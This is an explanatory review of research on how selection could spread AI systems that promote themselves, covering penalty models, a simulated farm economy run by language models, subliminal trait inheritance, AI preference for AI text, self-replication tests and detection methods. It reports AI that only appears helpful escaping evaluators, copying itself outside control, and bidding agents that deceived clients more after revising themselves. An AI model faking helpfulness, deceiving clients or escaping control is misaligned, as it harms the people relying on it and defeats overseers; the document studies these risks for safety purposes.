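To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them, even though they assumed that AI could not restore itself. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of normal earnings raised this to 36 per cent. The parameter ranges are guesses, and there is no record of shocks to show how often they happen, so neither figure is a probability of human survival. Lo and Zhao also assume the harm from self-directed AI in their population equation rather than deriving it from how an economy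 works.

### Why strong penalties can reward appearances

While people still control which AI systems run, they can penalise those that do not help by allowing them fewer copies. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a penalty, leaving out shocks and rewards. The first is openly self-directed. The second helps people and loses 10 per cent of its growth by doing so. The third only looks helpful and loses 15 per cent, and the fourth loses 20 per cent by copying itself outside people's control. Evaluators misjudge the first two types 10 per cent of the time, and the other two always avoid the penalty.

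| Penalty | Self-directed | Genuinely helpful | Apparently helpful | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

The table gives growth relative to self-directed AI without a penalty, with the fastest type in bold. A weak penalty does not slow self-directed AI enough. A very strong one slows genuine helpers, because evaluators sometimes penalise them by mistake, while AI that specialises in appearances is not penalised. Genuine help grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

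This supports better evaluation more than it supports mild penalties. If evaluators made mistakes only 5 per cent of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, genuine help would win under any penalty above about 11 per cent. This assumes that better evaluation would not also expose AI that fakes its helpfulness. If it did, genuine helpers would gain a further advantage.

People must also keep the ability to manage without AI, or they cannot credibly restrict it. Lo and Zhao assume that this independence is a disadvantage in normal times but protects people when AI fails. In one example, people must remain more than 40 per cent independent to impose a penalty strong enough to make helping worthwhile for AI. Selection among people maintains that much independence only if the chance of a serious AI failure is above 12 per cent per human generation. More reliable AI could therefore leave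 people less able to control it.

Helpfulness that people enforce may fade once they lose control. If people then support all AI equally and fully helpful instances have a 5 per cent disadvantage per generation, the ratio of these instances to self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. If people still target their support, the decline can be much slower and harder to recognise. In simulations of three such cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87 per cent over the first 50 AI generations, but it eventually fell towards values between 20 and 48 per cent, typically taking 600 to 2,200 generations to get close.

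### A farming economy that polices itself

Sylvain Chassang's *Interactive Alignment*, which Chassang first posted in July 2026 and revised in October, goes further and assumes that people have no control over AI after they write its first instructions. AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent chooses which seeds to plant.
2. A barley farm and a hops farm meet at random. They can make beer only if both agree to trade, and each can see the other's principles before deciding.
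3. Each agent sends part of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion.

Some farms then die. The survivors take over the empty places in proportion to what they invested, and each new farm inherits the principles of the survivor that took the place. An agent that gives more beer to people therefore gains fewer farms.

Plain altruists share with people and trade with anyone. If they give away half their beer and selfish farms give away none, a selfish farm invests twice as much. If, for illustration, every farm changes hands each round, selfish farms grow from 1 per cent of the total to a majority in seven rounds.

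An altruistic enforcer also refuses to trade with farms that give people too little. This stops selfish farms while they are rare, but a farm that shares with people and drops the trading rule does at least as well as an enforcer. As these farms become more common, selfish farms can find partners again. Chassang proves that every rule of this kind can break down, including a rule to trade only with enforcers, because a farm can always drop the last layer of enforcement without being punished.

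A norm enforcer closes this gap by also refusing partners that do not have a rule like its own. A farm that weakens any part of the rule loses its trading partners, so no small group of mutants can spread. However, the protection works only while norm enforcers are numerous. If u is the share of selfish farms and norm enforcers give away half their beer, the average amounts they invest are

0.5 × (1 − u) for a norm enforcer, and u for a selfish farm.

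Norm enforcers grow faster than selfish farms only if fewer than a third of farms are selfish. Above that share, they have too few partners and still give away half of what they make. A rare run of bad luck can push the population above that share, and getting back below it is much harder. In a population of ten farms with occasional mutations in both directions, the formula implies that norm enforcers would dominate only about 0.2 per cent of the time, and even less in larger populations.

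### Pragmatic norm enforcement

Pragmatic norm enforcers adjust their behaviour to their share of the population, so they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. While they are a minority, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer, as selfish farms do. Once they are at least half of the population, they can refuse to trade with other types, but they start sharing only when their majority is large enough for them to share and still grow as fast as selfish farms. If they will eventually give away half their beer, they must make up at least two thirds of all farms before they start.

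Chassang proves that when mutations are very rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time with only pragmatic ones. This is a weak guarantee, since two types that grew equally fast would each hold the population half the time. The result is much stronger under the thresholds he uses for his computations, where pragmatic farms refuse outsiders once they make up 50 per cent of the population, begin sharing at 85 per cent and share fully at 95 per cent. With 30 farms, his formulas then imply that the population consists only of pragmatic enforcers more than 99.9 per cent of the time (an illustration, not a figure from the paper).

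The calculation assumes that a selfish farm is as likely to become pragmatic as a pragmatic farm is to become selfish. Chassang considers this optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Pragmatism also harms people directly, because in this version pragmatic farms, like selfish ones, send them nothing when most farms are selfish.

### The simulation with language models

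To test these ideas, Chassang had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model make every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a constitution, a short list of written principles that was also its only memory. All farms in a run began with the same constitution, and each starting constitution had ten runs.

All four constitutions told farms to return at least half their beer to people, although the pragmatic one allowed 30 per cent when the partner made no commitment to share. Enforcers also rejected partners that did not promise to return at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers also required partners to be selective in their own trading. Pragmatic norm enforcers learned what share of all beer had gone to people in the previous round. If that share was above 40 per cent, they applied all their trading rules, and if it was below, they asked only that a partner return something.

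Forty farms changed hands each round. Each farm also had a 25 per cent chance that the language model would rewrite one principle of its constitution from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. The model then revised every constitution, with instructions to preserve existing information and add useful lessons, such as which seeds grew well.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer | Successful trades |
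|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain altruism | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcement | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Norm enforcement raised the share that people received, but it blocked so many trades that they got hardly any more beer than under altruistic enforcement. Pragmatic norm enforcers completed about as many trades as norm enforcers and made about as much beer, yet they sent people 25 per cent more, a difference that is only borderline significant (p-value of about 5 per cent). Chassang's explanation is that pragmatic norm enforcers are selective when this does not undermine their own growth, so farms that share with people fall less far behind the others.

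Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions, and under the first three it was down to about 6 per cent in the last 20 rounds. If altruists had kept giving away half of everything they made, people would have received about 8,500 units, nearly twice what they received under pragmatic enforcement, the best of the four. The principles usually changed gradually, becoming weaker or conditional, or giving way to advice about seeds and growth.

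The top and bottom of the ranking seem robust. Pragmatic enforcement sent people the most beer and plain altruism the least, both in ten runs with the smaller model Qwen3-8B and in two single runs with gpt-5-mini. Altruistic enforcement and norm enforcement swapped places in one of those single runs. Why pragmatic enforcement came first is less clear, because its constitution differed in several ways at once. Its farms had information about the whole population that the others lacked, and they kept giving people something in bad times, unlike pragmatic farms in the mathematical version.

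The way a language model rewrites principles may also cause some of the decline, even without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that helps to separate this effect from selection. Groups of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions. Agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt.

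Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent when agents were fined for wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent when they instead paid for each token (a word or part of one) they wrote. The token charge did not reward mistakes, but agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In a third group, where agents left at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone might change behaviour. Chassang reports no comparable test with random replacement.

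The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues also supports the basic idea behind targeting. Selection made the AI agents more useful when payment depended on whether the answer was right, even though they never learned the payment rule. But the task was arithmetic, which is an unusually easy case because anyone can check the answer.

### Comparison with the self-copying economy

With insurance, some AI can keep helping people indefinitely, and lineages that help less do worse in the long run. Ely and Szentes rule out this middle outcome when monitoring is imperfect. But Lo and Zhao's instances either help or do not, which gives people a large difference to detect, while Ely and Szentes' machines can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

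Suppose shocks also hit the self-copying economy once every 20 generations, and people restore only machines with normal records. With triangular noise and a largest error of 0.1, machines with h = 2 would disappear at the first shock. Machines with h = 1.01 would gain 1 per cent on efficient machines in each of the 19 normal generations, then lose only half a per cent more of their number at the shock, leaving them with a relative gain of about 20 per cent. Restoration could therefore remove obviously self-promoting machines without stopping the slow spread of small errors.

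Chassang's farms can police one another, which could matter most if people lost control of electricity and market prices could no longer stop self-promoting machines. But this works only if a farm's partner acts on the principles the farm sees in it. If a farm could promise half its beer and then keep all of it, enforcers would trade with it and it would invest twice as much as they did. Chassang acknowledges that it may be hard to verify that an AI agent applies its constitution to every decision.

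Small deviations are a problem even when every farm is honest. The enforcers in the simulation give away half their beer but accept partners that promise 40 per cent. A farm that openly gives 40 per cent keeps all its trading partners and invests a fifth more than the enforcers do, so it spreads. The gap between the two percentages leaves room for small deviations, as the range of normal signals does in Ely and Szentes' economy. Raising the minimum to 50 per cent would close the gap, but enforcers would have to reject any farm that fell even slightly short, and they would lose more trades whenever they misread a partner's principles.

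## What today's AI systems show about each link in the loop

In Ely and Szentes' economy, machines pass self-promotion on to their copies, buyers fail to screen it out, and it uses up electricity. For a similar loop to form today, AI systems would have to help build their successors, pass on a tendency to favour AI, and gain computing power because of that tendency. There is evidence for some of these links, but nobody seems to have observed the whole loop.

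| Link | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| New models inherit traits from old ones | Laboratory experiments, mostly with harmless traits |
| AI favours options that AI has written up | Laboratory experiments with models from 2024 or earlier |
| AI helps build AI | Everyday practice, according to a company's own figures |
| AI copies itself without help | Tests of separate skills in simplified settings |
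| Selection spreads agents that harm the group | Simulations |
| AI's own tendencies lead people to build too much AI | None |

### Inheritance through training data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through training data that never mentions the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and use the rest to train a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal, although this training included neither the instruction nor the word "cat".

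Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models, using 10,000 number sequences for each student. The original Qwen2.5-7B model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure rose to as much as 50.4 per cent with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it reached 97.9 per cent. A preference for dolphins did not transfer under any setting, and Llama 3.1 models showed no effect.

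The effect also depended on the training method and on using the same system prompt in training and testing. It appeared with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged, but vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The student that had mentioned wolves 50.4 per cent of the time did so only 12.9 per cent of the time when they tested it without a system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. That conclusion may not apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them.

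Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain it by a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour in a particular way. The student learns nearly the same direction by imitating the teacher's numbers. If this is right, building each new model from scratch would largely prevent subliminal learning between a company's models. It could still happen when a company trains several versions from one base model, as companies often do.

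### Whether traits fade over generations

Selection can only build on traits that are inherited for more than one generation, so Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the number experiment for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on number sequences from the previous generation.

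The three owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The teachers' first students mentioned owls in 56 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21 per cent. After the large first drop, the trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether it would eventually disappear or level off. They also chose two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' number sequences passed the filter, so a typical teacher might do worse. One that did worse produced so few usable sequences that the trait disappeared from its line of students.

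Fading at this rate would stop a small self-promoting error. Suppose that a machine in the worked economy has h = 1.1, but the excess over 1 shrinks by a tenth each generation, from 0.1 to 0.09 and so on. With the usual electricity, its line would grow to about 2.65 times its original size and then stop. If it started at 0.001 units, it would never reach 0.003, and people would hardly notice. If each generation inherited the error exactly, it would take over the economy. Nobody has tested whether a tendency to promote AI would fade as a preference for owls does.

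Traits can hold up better when the training data expresses them openly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for people. They then trained each new model on text from the one before. When every generation started from the original model, most traits faded or stayed about the same, though with enough data one trait lasted for at least 20 generations. When models learned from documents, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Stronger traits usually came with less coherent writing, and some models ended up producing little but emojis.

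Roe and colleagues find this reassuring, since a trait that does not grow cannot become more extreme by accident. But self-promotion only requires a trait to persist, not to grow. A machine with h = 1.1 spreads because its copies also have h = 1.1. The runs in which traits stayed constant are therefore closer to Ely and Szentes' assumption than the runs in which traits faded.

The trait grew reliably under one kind of training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The trait often kept growing until it was extreme when each round continued training the latest model, but growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original. The setup imitates users who always prefer the newest model's answers. It shows what would follow from that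 preference, but because the researchers built the preference into the experiment, the result is not evidence that users have it.

A bad trait may not fade even when nobody intends to pass it on. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that repeatedly training open models on their own outputs can steadily worsen their safety behaviour.

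### Preference for AI-written text

If AI systems choose what to buy, they may favour sellers that use AI. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested this with descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films. Each item had one description written by a person and one written by each of five language models. The same five models then chose between the human and AI descriptions, seeing each pair in both orders.

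Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices. Models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while people preferred them 36 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55 to 76 per cent for models and 29 per cent for people.

Żatuchin then asked whether each model preferred its own writing. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was to the others, and how much each model favoured AI text in general, the extra preference for its own text was 1.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the data are consistent with no such preference. The experiment would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2. Żatuchin's company sells measurements of how AI systems describe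 brands. Żatuchin declares this interest in the paper, and the calculations use public data.

Unlike a preference for one's own writing, a shared taste for AI writing does not by itself help one AI lineage grow faster than another, though it can give AI an advantage over people. It favors a lineage only if that lineage's models write more attractive text than others do. Here, the gap between the models with the most and least attractive text was 18 to 26 points within each set of items. A model that wrote more attractive text would therefore win more business from every AI buyer, regardless of who built the buyer.

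The experiment also didn't test self-promotion directly, because the models chose a product for its description, and the product need not have contained any AI. If AI buyers became common, sellers would have a reason to pay for AI writing that human customers like less. This could waste some resources, but nobody has measured how much. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

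Preference for related models may matter more when AI helps evaluate AI. Żatuchin cites work by Awuni and colleagues in which AI judges raised the scores of other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues found increases of 6.6 and 11.5 points in two families. But in Laurito's data, the only two models from the same company did not favour each other. A family preference could affect how a model grades its possible successors, even if the model never favoured its own text.

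### AI's part in building AI

AI already does much of the work of building AI, at least by one company's account. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

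These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them and used its own models to produce the ratings behind the second. The company reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Having AI write most of the code has therefore sped up progress by far less than a factor of five, perhaps because people still have to choose the problems, check the results and wait for experiments to finish.

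The loop depends less on the share of code AI writes than on who decides how much AI to build, because a machine's h in Ely and Szentes' model is a decision about quantity. Claude could write all of Anthropic's code without affecting how many copies of Claude the company runs. A model could increase that number without writing any code if managers followed its advice on how many chips to buy. The figures do show a possible route for inheritance, because code that AI writes can shape how the next model learns.

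### Copying without human help

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has separately tested the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without help. Current models can do many of the steps in simplified settings. The institute cautions that this does not show they could complete the whole sequence under real conditions, where security measures and monitoring would hinder them.

AI can promote itself without this link as long as owners supply the electricity and buy the copies. But if AI could copy itself without help, market prices might no longer constrain it.

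### Selection among agents

People today choose among AI assistants, and they may copy the choices of others who seem to do well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 512 users. Each user had an assistant based on one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The models wrote the assistants' strategies in advance as short computer programs, which played repeated games against one another.

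In one game, each player can keep one unit or give it to a common fund. The fund doubles and everyone shares it equally, so each player in a group of n gets back 2/n of their contribution. That is half a unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. A player therefore always earns more in a given round by keeping the unit, but if everybody gives, each gets 2 units instead of 1. The other two games are about preventing a shared disaster and preserving a natural resource.

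After each generation, every user compared earnings with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. Users could not see the strategy itself. Small random changes kept all combinations available. The table shows averages at the end of 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Group-minded assistants, groups of 4 | Group-minded assistants, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
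|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Natural resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

In large groups, selfish assistants took over and almost everyone did badly. Small groups did better, probably because some happened to contain only group-minded assistants and earned enough that others copied them.

This complicates the comparison between AI development and dog breeding. The simulated users controlled which assistants spread and chose those that earned the most for their owners. The result was still bad for the users as a group, because the assistants' selfishness mostly harmed other people. A self-promoting machine has a similar effect, since its owner can break even while everyone has fewer goods to buy. But the selfish assistants did not use resources to make more assistants. They spread only because users copied them. The simulated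 users also had no brand loyalty and could switch assistants freely.

The simulation also left out some ordinary remedies. The assistants were anonymous and could not talk to one another, so they could not build reputations or refuse bad partners. When Chassang's simulated farms could refuse partners, people received more, although sharing still declined over time.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how individual agents adapt to competition. In 50 invented situations, two AI agents competed for a contract. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the agents claimed. Another copy of GPT-4o had the true information and counted the false claims. After a session, an agent could reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions.

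The table shows the results when the instructions did not mention deception. "Deceptive turns" is the share of an agent's contributions to the conversation that contained something misleading.

| Bidding agent | Win rate before | Win rate after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
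| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six agents won more often and deceived more after a single revision. But they had already been making at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, so competition increased a behaviour that was already common. It is unclear how much of their success came from deception. The agents might also have learned other ways to write better bids, and some that were told to rely on honesty also won most of their contracts. Yet even among these agents, the study counted more than five false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, though in a smaller share of their turns.

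Ying and colleagues did not test their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. To test it, they would have needed to add a few honest agents to a population of deceptive ones and see whether the honest ones became more common. Their agents revised themselves once and left no descendants, so the experiment shows adaptation within an agent but not selection. Such adaptation could supply variation for selection to act on.

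The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues comes closer, because copies of successful agents replaced bankrupt ones and the payment rule changed how the agents worked. But the researchers decided what counted as success and how many agents there would be. None of these studies let an AI agent gain more copies by persuading people to buy more AI.

### Spending and electricity

The resources going into AI are very large. Four technology companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77 per cent, from 410 billion dollars in 2025 to 725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, later raised their plans. Not all of this money goes into AI, but data centres and chips account for much of the increase.

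*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. If it ran at full power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours of electricity, which is an upper limit rather than measured use.

People decide on this spending, so the totals do not show self-promotion. The same 725 billion dollars would be evidence of it if companies had relied on AI forecasts that overstated how much AI they needed, but none of the published totals separate such spending from the rest. The test for excess capital is also unreliable for a single fast-growing industry.

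### How to detect AI that over-promotes AI

Detecting the loop would require measuring whether a model recommends too much AI, whether its successors inherit that tendency, and whether models with a stronger tendency gain more resources.

For the first, researchers could give a model decisions that have a known best answer. For example, they could ask it whether a firm should sort its invoices with a large AI model, a small one or an ordinary program. A model that mistakenly chose too much AI as often as too little would be unreliable but not self-promoting. If it chose too much more often than too little, that would be the closest equivalent to an h above 1.

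The design would have to rule out simpler explanations. The same writer should describe all the options, because models favour AI-written text whatever it describes. The order of the options should also vary, because in Żatuchin's data the share of choices that went to the first option ranged from 11 to 92 per cent, depending on the models and texts. Human advisers should face the same decisions, since people might also recommend too much AI.

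Detecting a small bias requires a large test. Suppose two options are equally good but one uses more AI, so an unbiased model would choose it half the time. With 10,000 independent choices, researchers could measure the bias to within about 1 percentage point. They would need a million to get within 0.1 points. Software can be tested that many times, but repeating the same question a million times would not be enough. Żatuchin found that results for particular pairs of models varied up to seven times as much as the number of trials would predict. In that kind of experiment, going from five models to eight would improve the chance of detecting a small effect about as much as running fifteen times as many trials.

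To test inheritance, researchers could train one set of successors on a biased model's output and another on an unbiased model's output, then give both the same decisions. They should test the successors under the conditions in which people will use them, because a test under other conditions could miss a trait that is still there. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, their tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of the models' internal activity still showed the trait. When the researchers added the internal change from one of these models to the original model, it began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

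Researchers may also not know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method for this. They use one teacher to generate training data for several unrelated tasks and train a fresh copy of the same model on each. Every copy's weights change in their own way. Skills that matter for some tasks and not others appear in varying amounts, but a trait that the teacher passes on regardless of the task should appear in nearly the same amount each time. The method looks for the direction of change that is most consistent. It computes

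û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary from task to task.

With only two directions that vary independently, this amounts to dividing each average by its variance. Suppose a skill has an average change of 5 and a variance of 4, while a hidden trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill has the larger average, but after the division it scores 1.25 and the trait scores 100. Researchers can then exaggerate the trait's direction in the model and see what changes. In the experiments, models with an exaggerated trait began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

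Egan and colleagues tested the method only on animal preferences in one small model. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also relies on the trait not being useful for the tasks. A preference for owls does not help with arithmetic, but a tendency to recommend AI might help a model with tasks about designing AI systems. The method could then fail to separate the tendency from the skill, unless most of the tasks had nothing to do with AI.

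The third measurement needs records held mostly by AI companies and their large customers. They would have to compare each model version's bias with the computing power it received in the next period. Suppose that three versions start with equal shares of computing power and recommend AI too often by 0, 1 and 2 percentage points. If their computing power grows by 0, 10 and 20 per cent and their biases stay the same, the average bias rises from 1 to about 1.06 points in one period. The change is small, but it would add up if it continued.

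Such a pattern would not prove that the bias caused the growth. More capable models might attract more customers and also recommend AI too often. The bias would still spread, as would any trait that successful models share. To test whether the bias caused the growth, a company could remove it from some copies of a model, leave their other abilities unchanged, and see whether the edited copies received less computing power than the unedited ones. If they received just as much, the company could correct the bias without losing business.
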